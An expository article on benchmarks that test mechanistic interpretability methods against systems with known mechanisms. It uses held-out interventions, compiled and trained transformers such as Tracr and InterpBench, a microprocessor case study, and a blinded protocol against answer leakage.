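# Benchmarks for recovering causal mechanisms in modular systems using held-out interventions

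## What does it mean to recover a mechanism, and why is ordinary behaviour not enough to test it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying which internal parts matter, how they connect, and what each one computes. These explanations are hard to check because nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinarily trained network. A benchmark for mechanism recovery therefore uses a system whose mechanism is known to the evaluator but hidden from the method under test. The method runs experiments on the system and produces an account of how it works. The evaluator compares that account with the true mechanism and with the outcomes of held-out interventions, which are experiments whose results were withheld from the method.

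### Composed systems and causal models

The systems studied here are modular, or composed, meaning that distinct components produce the output by passing signals to one another. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) gives an example in which a ball strikes a domino, the domino presses a button and the button releases a gate. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the components may be whole layers, single neurons, or attention heads (units that carry information from one position in the text to another). Something counts as a component if an experimenter can interfere with it separately from the rest.

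A causal graph has an arrow from one component to another when the first directly affects the second. For the chain reaction, the graph is ball → domino → button → gate. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) says, roughly, that P directly affects X, or is a parent of X, if all the other variables can be fixed so that changing P alone changes X. In symbols, there is a setting z of the other variables and two values p and p′ of P with F(z, p) ≠ F(z, p′), where F is the function that computes X. The setting z need not ever occur in normal operation.

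A structural causal model, or SCM, is a causal graph together with those functions, one for each variable. The graph of the chain reaction has an arrow from ball to domino, and the SCM adds the rule that the domino falls if the ball strikes it. You can run an SCM by choosing the inputs, computing each component in order, and reading off the output.

Here is a system small enough to run by hand. The inputs x1 and x2 are binary, and

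- A = x1 AND x2
- B = A
- C = A
- Y = B OR C

Y is the output. B and C are two copies of the same signal, and either of them suffices to switch Y on.

### Ways of interfering

An intervention forces a component to a chosen value, or replaces its signal, while the rest of the system computes as usual. Formally, a constant replaces the component's function. If the small system receives the input (1,1) and we force B to 0, A is still 1, so C is still 1, and Y is 0 OR 1, which is 1.

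An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's signal and puts another value in its place. The choice of value can affect the result. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs. B averages 1/4 over the four possible inputs, but B never takes that value, and "B OR C" is not defined for it. A real network does return an output for such a value, but that output may not resemble anything the network does normally. Resample ablation uses the component's value from a run on another input, so B might receive the 0 it has on input (0,1). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an internal value. They generally prefer values from a related input, because these tend to push the network less far outside its usual range.

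*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six further choices, including whether the experimenter replaces a component's whole output or only what travels along a single connection, and which positions in the text the replacement covers. These choices affect results. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that a different ablation can lead a search to different components.

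Activation patching copies a component's internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one layer's values with the saved ones. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that layer was involved in processing the landmark. The prompts share their language and grammar, so the patch doesn't change those. The experimenter repeats this for every layer of interest.

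The effect of a patch can depend heavily on its direction. Noising copies a value from a corrupted run, on altered input, into a clean run that shows the behaviour, to find what breaks it. Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run to find what restores the behaviour. In Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate example, noising either input alone changes nothing, because the other input still carries the signal, but denoising either one alone restores the output. B and C behave the same way. On input (0,0), patching in the value of either B or C from (1,1) turns Y on, but setting either one alone to 0 does nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the same can happen in an idealised network model, with cases in which every single patch flips the output but no single ablation does.

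A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is claimed to carry out a behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full system's output when the experimenter ablates everything outside it. In the small system, the circuit that runs through A and B to Y is perfectly faithful, because setting C to 0 leaves all four outputs unchanged. The circuit through A and C is also perfectly faithful, but neither circuit is the whole mechanism.

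### What a method submits

A benchmark can require a directed graph, a role for each component, and predicted outputs under interventions. For the small system, a correct graph has the arrows x1 → A, x2 → A, A → B, A → C, B → Y and C → Y. In a correct list of roles, A is an AND gate, and B and C are redundant copies of A. One correct prediction is that Y is 0 on every input when B and C are both set to 0.

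A component's role can be a function ("computes AND") or a relation to other components ("stands in for C"). *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a test system with planted relational roles. The system has 24 components with scrambled names, some of which form redundant pairs. Removing one member of a pair has little effect, but removing both disables the module they serve, so no experiment on one member alone would reveal that role.

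Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, and both from the way the roles depend on one another. If ablating a component changes the output, the component is causally relevant. The ablation may not identify its role, however, because the same change may fit several accounts of what the component was doing, and part of the change may come from how the rest of the system reacted to the ablation.

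A full SCM would satisfy all three requests at once, and some benchmarks require one. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) requires an executable causal model over binary variables. A program fixes the intervened variables, computes the others from the submitted formulas, and compares the result with the recorded one. Two formulas that look different but behave alike earn the same credit. The formulas also determine the graph, since one variable is a parent of another exactly when flipping it can change the value of the other's formula.

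When a method submits less than an SCM, getting one answer right does not guarantee that its other answers are right. Suppose a method returns the correct graph of six arrows but takes the output Y to be B AND C. It matches the system on every ordinary input, but it wrongly predicts that ablating B alone switches Y off.

### A rival account that passes sixteen tests

The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose a method reports that Y depends directly on A, with Y = A, and that B and C copy A but affect nothing. The table gives the true system's output first and the reported system's second.

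| Input (x1, x2) | No intervention | A set to 0 | B set to 0 | C set to 0 | B and C both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | **0 / 1** |

The two mechanisms give the same output on all four inputs, both without intervention and when A, B or C alone is set to 0, so they match on all 16 outputs. They differ only when B and C are both set to 0, and then on a single input.

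B is a parent of Y because changing B while C stays at 0 changes Y. But B and C are copies, so in normal running they are always both 0 or both 1, and this situation never occurs. If A, B and C stay as they are and Y can be any function of all three, that function must be defined for eight combinations of values. Ordinary inputs produce only two of them (all 0 and all 1). The outputs for the other six are unconstrained, so 2⁶ = 64 different functions match the system's ordinary behaviour. The three single ablations produce two more combinations, which cuts the number to 16. The double ablation produces one more, which cuts it to 8 and rules out the rival.

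Running more ordinary inputs cannot help here, because there are only four, and it does not help in general either. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that for any learner restricted to observation, the worst-case expected error rate under intervention is at least half the largest disagreement among the models that fit the data. This bound depends on which situations the data cover and not on the number of samples, so even unlimited data from the same situations would not lower it.

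They also showed the problem in networks trained on images of three coloured handwritten digits, where the hue of the ink tracked the size of the number. After 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the experimenters edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Hue-based labels differed from the shape-based labels equally often. A network that relied on hue could therefore score perfectly on held-out images.

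Intervening is therefore necessary, but some interventions are not enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) illustrates this with refusals. If certain internal values of a language model differ between the prompts it refuses and the prompts it answers, that is a correlation. Overwriting the values and checking whether the refusals change gives stronger evidence, but more than one explanation may still fit the result.

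A single intervention can separate the two accounts. Forcing B to 1 does so, since the true Y is then 1 on every input while the rival's Y still follows A. The rival had been tested on only three interventions, all of which switched components off, and these failed to separate it from the true account. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) distinguishes the answers to all single-variable interventions from the answers to the full set, which includes joint interventions. For A, B and C, there are 6 single interventions and 26 in total, since each component can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, and one of the 27 combinations leaves everything alone.

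Another way to expose it is path patching, in which a patch to one component reaches only one chosen target. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing direct effects from those that pass through an intermediary. If an experimenter changes only the value of A that Y would receive directly, Y would change under the rival account. In the true system, Y stays the same because A has no direct connection to it.

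In some systems, switching off one thing at a time is enough. *Causal Discovery in Action* proves that blocking single objects identifies the graph of a chain reaction, assuming that blocking any object reliably stops everything after it. The two-copy system violates that assumption because Y continues when B is blocked.

How often do real systems break it? Often enough to worry about, I would not put it more strongly than two examples allow.

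Hu and colleagues describe an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has prepared, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. In a 2016 experiment, researchers briefly silenced one half, and the activity in that half was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Together, these results showed that either half could keep the plan going and restore the other, which silencing only one half could not have established.

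The other is GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers have studied closely. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", and three attention heads help write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three changes the model's margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical readings on every measurement of single components in the intact model. B and C are active copies, not dormant ones, but a search by single ablations misses them for much the same reason.

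Agreement on the interventions already tried is thus not enough to identify the mechanism, just as agreement on inputs is not. Batzoglou reports results for a conventional search program on 250 problems in which the order of the variables was given. The program found a model that exactly reproduced every training intervention in 98% of cases, but the model also reproduced every held-out intervention in only about 60%.

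### When an explanation matches a network

So far, an account has counted as matching a system if the two give the same outputs. Real explanations are coarser than the networks they explain, with perhaps three variables standing for thousands of neurons, so comparing them requires a translation between the variables and the neurons. Causal abstraction is the theory of that translation, and Geiger and colleagues give its fullest statement for neural networks.

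Informally, we match each variable in the explanation to a group of components in the network, with a rule for converting the group's values into the variable's values. We ignore components that correspond to nothing in the explanation. Suppose we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the explanation's variables. The explanation is an abstraction of the network if we always get the same result by translating the intervention first, applying it to the explanation and running that.

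The usual test is the interchange intervention, an activation patch made in both the network and the explanation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task on two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The explanation compares two variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal". On the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. Copying in the second variable's value from a run on (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where the second pair does match, changes the explanation's answer to True. If the network works as the explanation describes, patching the corresponding neurons must change its answer to True as well. Geiger and colleagues checked that the network and explanation agree on every such swap for a small network with hand-set weights. Interchange intervention accuracy is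 the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

The same test applies to the rival account. It pairs each of the four original inputs with each of the four as a source, and copies the value of B from the source run into the original run. Under the rival account, this never changes Y. In the true system, it switches Y on whenever the source is (1,1) and the original input is not. This happens in 3 of the 16 pairs, so the rival account's accuracy is 13/16. A test that used only a few of the pairs could easily miss those three.

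Deleting B and C from the rival leaves x1, x2, A and Y, with Y = A. This is a correct abstraction of the true system, because B and C together pass A on to Y unchanged. The rival was wrong only about B and C. Whether an explanation is right therefore depends on which components it covers and how its variables line up with them, and being free to choose that alignment creates further difficulties.

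## How can anyone build a system whose true mechanism is known?

The two-copy system in the previous section has a known mechanism because it consists of four written formulas. A benchmark needs the same certainty about a neural network. Researchers can compile a program directly into a network's weights, which makes the mechanism certain but the network unusual. They can also train a network to follow a chosen causal graph, which gives more ordinary weights, but they must then check that the training worked. Or they can study a machine that engineers designed, such as a microprocessor. Other benchmarks get their ground truth in different ways. Pando plants rules, ReplaySCM uses symbolic causal models without a network, and researchers have exhaustively measured effects in a model of fly vision.

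### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). RASP offers only operations that a transformer can perform, so a reader can work out from a program how many layers and attention heads it needs.

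There are two kinds of operation. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position in the text from the values already there. This roughly matches an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, roughly as an attention head does. "Select" marks which positions each position should read, and "aggregate" averages the values there.

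Lindner and colleagues' main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. (A token is a unit of text, here a single letter.)

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages is_x over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

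Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program's graph, in which the tokens feed is_x, and is_x and the positions feed frac_prevs.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are.
3. It turns each operation into a block of weights. Here is_x becomes an MLP, and the other two lines become one attention head.
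4. It assigns the blocks to layers, in an order that respects the graph.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. It has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but only the first MLP and the second attention layer do anything.

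An evaluator with this program knows the graph and the roles, and can work out the result of any intervention by hand. For example, forcing is_x to 1 at the third position changes the averages to 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and the network should return the same numbers up to a small error. The error arises because attention weights are never exactly zero, though Tracr scales them so that they come very close. The compiler does not translate every program correctly, so Tracr includes a validator that catches some of the failures.

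The mechanism is certain only for the compiled network, because a network that learns the same task from examples may solve it differently. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that when RASP's creators trained transformers on tasks for which they had programs, the attention patterns matched the programs' to varying degrees, and only partially for reversing a string.

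Compiled networks are also unusually easy to interpret. Each variable has its own dimensions, so anyone who inspects the residual stream can nearly read off the mechanism. Attention either selects a position or ignores it, and the network gives a definite answer where a language model would give probabilities. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a method. They suggest rotating the residual stream to hide the variables, or compressing it.

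They tested compression by training one matrix to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all the other weights frozen. The training penalised any departure from the original network in the final output or in any layer's output. The fraction program shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way.

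The difference came from one variable, the position each number should move to. The original network encodes it by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed network seems to encode it as a quantity along a single dimension. A benchmark could probably still use the compiler's labels to test which layer computes the target position, but it could not use them to test how the network represents that position. Even a small amount of training altered the mechanism, despite a penalty against exactly this kind of change.

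### TracrBench and what came after

RASP programs are slow to write, and a benchmark needs many of them. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, assembled 121 programs with their compiled networks. They asked language models to write the programs and checked that each program ran without errors, matched a Python version on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validator, compiled into weights, and still matched on the same inputs after compilation. GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, wrote 57 of 101 test programs correctly with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand.

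They recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them. They reason that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, while the reverse need not hold. The first claim is a little too strong because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, some methods might depend on features that only real networks have.

Most of the programs are short, with 3 to 10 RASP functions, although the longest has 43. Many also apply a single function, such as cosine or squaring, to each number separately. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations and can compile them as a lookup table in an MLP. Such a network has a known mechanism but hardly any graph to recover, so the number of programs overstates how much the collection tests.

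Some researchers generated large numbers of random RASP programs and used the compiled networks to train decompilers, which try to turn weights back into a program. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that such programs are often hard to decipher and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles a different symbolic language, designed for decoder transformers, the type that generates text. The most important development for benchmarks was training new networks to follow the compiled programs.

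### Training a network to obey a graph

The interchange intervention, which the previous section used to test an explanation, can also serve as a training target. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training. They match each variable V of a chosen causal model to a group of neurons Π(V), and make the same swap in both, from a source input s into a base input b. Training moves the network's output towards the causal model's. The loss is

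L_IIT = Σ over b, s of Loss( C(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) ),

where C is the causal model, N is the network, and the arrow means "takes its value from the run on s". If this loss is zero for every variable and every pair of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues' smallest example is a network that computes x1 AND x2. It has two hidden units,

- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
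- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

and it answers True if h1 + h2 is greater than 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. The causal model has two variables, V1 = x1 and V2 = x2, which correspond to h1 and h2.

When the base is (0,1) and the first variable is copied from the source (1,0), the causal model has V1 = 1 and V2 = 1, so it outputs True. The network has h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs False. Each hidden unit carries a little of the other input, and the sum exceeds 1 on the input (1,1) only because of those small contributions. Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail in this way, so interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training update raises it to 100%.

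However, the update leaves the two small weights at 0.05, so x2 still affects h1. By the strict definition of a parent, the network still has an arrow that the causal model lacks, although the effect is now too weak to change any True or False answer. A score of 100% therefore guarantees that the network's answers match the graph, but the network may still differ slightly from the graph internally.

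Geiger and colleagues developed the method to improve networks, and others have used it for that purpose. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to forecasts for people with type 1 diabetes. A benchmark also requires the evaluator to know what the rest of the network is doing.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that interchange intervention training never intervenes on components that have no counterpart in the causal model, so these may end up influencing the output. In their example, the target function is 3x + 2 and the network adds up three components. One is meant to carry the whole calculation and holds 3x + 2, and the other two hold x and −x. The extra two cancel on every ordinary input and whenever the experimenter swaps the first component, so the training loss L_IIT is zero. But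 if the experimenter swaps only the component that holds x, the output is wrong by s − b, where b is the original input and s is the input that supplied the swapped value.

Their remedy is strict interchange intervention training. It adds a strictness loss,

L_strict = Σ over b, s of Loss( y_b, N(b; U ← s) ),

where U is a component outside the planted circuit and y_b is the correct output for the base. Replacing U's value should leave the answer alone, and training penalises the network if it does not. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's output with the correct one when nobody intervenes.

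The original version swaps one outside component at a time, so it also misses pairs of outside components that are redundant copies, like B and C in the two-copy system. For the networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues included each outside component in the swap with probability one half. Some swaps then include both copies, which exposes the redundancy, and some include only one of a cancelling pair.

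### InterpBench and its planted circuits

The InterpBench benchmark contains 86 small transformers. Eighty-five follow compiled RASP programs, 59 of which come from TracrBench. The other follows a simplified, hand-written version of the circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John". Most layers have more attention heads than the program needs, so some heads lie outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based networks and the name-choosing one. They trained the 16 until every swap in a validation set, whether inside or outside the circuit, gave the right answer.

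The researchers checked that the networks use the planted circuits by replacing one component's value with its value from another input and measuring how often the output changed. Outside the circuit, the typical component had no effect in any of the 17 networks, and no component changed the output more than 9% of the time. In 11 of the 16 program-based networks, replacing any circuit component changed the output essentially every time. Networks trained without the strictness loss did much worse, and components outside their circuits often had large effects.

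In the same data, the network that simply returns its input has at least one component that the benchmark labels as part of the circuit but that had no measurable effect when swapped. A method would lose points for correctly leaving it out.

When Gupta and colleagues replaced single components with their average, those outside the planted circuit again had almost no effect. When they set components to zero, some outside ones had large effects. In a network that compares opening and closing brackets, the median outside component changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues allow that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strictness loss may explain the result, because it stops an outside component from varying with the input but still lets it add a constant on which later layers rely. A constant carries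 no information about the input, so it cannot encode the answer. However, a discovery method that uses zero ablation could still report the component as important, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

The hardest test was to replace everything outside the circuit at once. If the planted circuit were the whole mechanism, the network should have kept working. When the replacements were averages, the 14 networks that classify inputs kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The two that return a number did worse. For the one described above, which computes the fraction of x's, no answers were within 0.05 of the correct value, about 84% were within 0.25, and 99% were within 0.5. The 99% figure means little because the correct answer always lies between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would score 100%.

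Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to the size of the intervention, since replacing many components together can put a network in a state unlike any it normally reaches. The training may also contribute, because they trained these 16 networks with swaps of one outside component at a time, which didn't require the networks to work with all of them ablated. I would trust the labels as a guide to which single components matter, but be more careful with any score computed by ablating everything else.

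### How discovery methods scored

After planting the circuits, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output, tries removing each connection, and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as many components as possible without harming the output, and a second version masks connections instead. Edge attribution patching uses gradients (the output's sensitivity to tiny changes) to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A refined version averages gradients over several steps between two inputs.

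Each method ranked the connections, and its score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table compares ACDC with the other methods on the 16 networks. The middle column estimates the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than one from the other method.

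| ACDC against | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but tests on networks built with known circuits revealed one. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that edge attribution patching with averaged gradients is as good as ACDC. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a difference across 16 small networks doesn't show that there is none.

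Plain edge attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how the networks were trained. The method relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. This weakens their claim that InterpBench is a worst-case test, in which a method that fails on these simple networks will also fail on large language models. A method that fails here because of the small gradients could do better on a network with ordinary ones.

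Strict training made the weights look more natural. For the fraction program, the weight distribution in one layer was far closer to a conventionally trained network's than the compiled model's was. This similarity does not establish whether the results transfer.

### Making circuits share components

Each InterpBench network performs one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same parts. Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Gupta and colleagues suggested planting many circuits in each network as a next step, and follow-up work began to do so in 2024.

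It started from four simple tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether opening brackets outnumber closing ones, deleting immediate repeats, and deleting every repeat. Each task had its own causal model and a plan for which heads and MLPs should implement it. The researchers then trained several of these circuits into one transformer. A marker at the start of each input indicated the task. The circuits used separate attention heads but shared MLPs.

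Sharing components between tasks makes a circuit harder to recover. Ablating a shared MLP damages every task that uses it, so the damage does not reveal which task it serves or what it does for that task. Its role also depends on the task marker, so no single description fits all inputs. A method with a fixed threshold could also discard a component that serves only one of two equally common tasks, because the component's average effect over all inputs is at most half its effect on that task's inputs.

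Swaps between tasks also make the system harder to build. If the base is a bracket problem and the source is a string of letters, copying the task marker from the source means the network has to remove repeated letters from a string of brackets. The causal model must specify what happens in this case before anyone can train on it. The researchers replaced symbols from the wrong task with random symbols from the right one, which works but is arbitrary.

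The ground truth for these networks is less complete than for the single-task ones. The plan specifies which MLP takes part in which circuit but does not specify what individual neurons do, in the hope that training alone would make them polysemantic. The researchers did not get as far as checking whether it had. So if a method for separating overlapping signals finds none in these networks, the method may have failed, or there may have been none to find.

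### A machine that people designed

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies a machine that engineers built for ordinary use, whereas all the systems so far were made to be test cases. The machine is the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's early game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough to simulate it running games. Engineers understand the chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the unit that does arithmetic.

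Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and applied the standard methods of neuroscience, with three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. In the experiment closest to ablation, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors perform small general steps, such as part of an addition, that a particular game happened to need, so it would be misleading to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

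The other methods only observed the chip, either its wiring or its activity.

| Method | What it found | How this compares with the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | Some transistors closely follow the brightness of the last pixel | The five examples have no direct connection with brightness |
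| Correlating transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | Very simple interactions produce the same pattern |
| Averaging activity by region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
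| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

Most of these findings describe real patterns in the data. Jonas and Kording object that the patterns together do not explain how the chip processes information, and that more data of the same kind would not help.

The study has limits as a benchmark. Jonas and Kording used their own knowledge of the chip to judge whether the results amounted to understanding, and nobody submitted an explanation for blind scoring. They describe their use of the methods as naive. Only the transistor experiment intervened on the chip, and it disabled one transistor at a time while the chip started up a game. Jonas and Kording suggest that the same experiment would have revealed more if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic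 operation. The results are therefore reason for caution about observation and single ablations, but they don't show how well a method would do with many joint interventions on well-chosen inputs.

An evaluator who uses a designed machine must also decide in advance which level of description a method should recover. Jonas and Kording had a list of the chip's transistors and wires from the start, which is a complete causal graph of the chip, but they wanted a higher-level account in terms of registers and adders.

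### What a planted mechanism must satisfy

A planted mechanism can serve as ground truth only if the network uses it. Correct outputs do not establish this, as with the AND network before its update. The evaluator needs to swap the value of each planted variable and check that the output changes as the causal model predicts. The evaluator has to repeat this check after any further training, such as compression.

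The components outside the mechanism must also not carry the answer. To check this, the evaluator should replace them both one at a time and in groups, because single replacements miss redundant copies and some group replacements miss pairs whose effects cancel. The replacement values should come from other inputs as well as from averages and zeros, so that a constant contribution is not mistaken for a hidden copy of the circuit.

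Finally, every arrow in the stated graph must have an effect, and swapping one component at a time can fail to establish this even when every swap gives the expected result. Suppose the planted mechanism computes A, copies it to B, C and D, and outputs the majority vote of the three copies. Swapping one copy never changes the vote. A network that ignored the copies and read A directly would therefore pass every test that swaps one component, and interchange intervention training that swaps one variable at a time would give it a loss of zero, even though the three arrows from the copies to the output would have no effect in that network. Swapping two copies together distinguishes the network from the planted mechanism, because the majority vote follows the two changed copies while the network's output still follows A.

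## What must be hidden from the people and programs being tested?

After planting a mechanism and checking that the network uses it, an evaluator must make sure that contestants (the research teams or programs being tested) can find it only by experimenting. The evaluator must hide more than the answer key, because the answer can leak in other ways.

### How answers leak

The most obvious leak is a component's name. If a file lists a component of the two-copy system as "backup_of_C", the label reveals its role. The order of a list can also reveal part of the graph. If the evaluator lists the system's six variables in the order of computation, every arrow must run from an earlier variable to a later one, which halves the possible arrows from 30 to 15.

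The data can reveal the causal order of the variables even when the order in which they are listed does not. If a program generates a chain in which each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a contestant can recover the causal order by sorting them. Researchers call this varsortability. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that infer causal graphs from tables of data, cites it to show that a method may exploit the data generator instead of recovering causal structure.

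Knowing how the evaluator generates systems also helps in other ways. A likely example comes from DREAM3, a computational biology competition in which contestants reconstructed simulated gene networks. *ENNET*, a paper on a later method, reports a belief that the winners had relied on the simulator's Gaussian measurement noise. In the next round, the noise grew with each gene's activity (Greenfield, Madar and colleagues, 2010, *DREAM4*), and the same method came seventh. Stronger competitors could also explain the lower rank.

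Contestants can look up the answer if researchers have already published an analysis of the test network, and a language-model agent may recall it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes two tasks chosen because they had not been studied.

Contestants who can run the scoring interventions themselves can predict the outcomes without understanding how the system works. The two-copy system has four possible inputs and 26 interventions on A, B and C, so they could record all 104 outputs in a table and look up each answer. This is hard to prevent with neural networks, because many interpretability methods need the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run any intervention.

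Leaderboard scores can reveal the hidden answers. Suppose the evaluator asks for 20 yes-or-no predictions and reports how many are right. A contestant can submit once, then change one answer at a time. If the score rises, the original answer was wrong. Twenty submissions are enough to recover all 20 answers, because the contestant can work out the last answer from the first score and the other 19 answers.

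A language model may reveal its rule if someone asks, and evaluators can also give too much away. Stephen Casper challenged researchers in 2023 to reverse-engineer two small networks, and published an image as a hint for one of them. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper regrets this because the hint let one person find the answer by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability.

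### A blinded protocol

The evaluator should start with a newly built system, so that no published analysis covers it. The rest of the protocol has six steps.

1. **Shuffle the component names.** The evaluator replaces the names with random codes and scrambles the list, which removes the hints in names and list order. In a transformer, the evaluator can also reorder the attention heads within a layer, together with their weights. The output stays the same because the layer adds up the heads' contributions. The order of the layers remains visible to anyone who can watch the network run.

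2. **Fix the answer key and commit to it.** The key contains the graph, the roles, the held-out outcomes and the scoring rule. The evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file but that nobody can feasibly match with a different file. This stops the evaluator from changing the key or the pass mark after seeing the answers. The file should also include a long random string. With its variables in a known order, the two-copy system has only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible graphs, so a contestant could otherwise hash a key for each one and look for a match.

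3. **Split the interventions.** Contestants may run some interventions, and the evaluator reserves others for scoring. To enforce this, the evaluator keeps the network on its own server and returns only permitted measurements, so nobody can look up the reserved outcomes. The permitted interventions must still be able to settle the question. Single ablations alone, for example, would not separate the two-copy system from the rival account in the first section.

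4. **Set a query budget.** Every contestant gets the same number of runs, too few to tabulate the system's behaviour. One DREAM7 challenge, which Cokelaer, Bansal and colleagues (2016), in *DREAMTools*, describe, gave contestants a virtual budget for buying simulated experiments on a network with hidden parameters.

5. **Take one submission.** The evaluator reveals no scores until all the answers are in, so contestants cannot use the scores to work out the key.

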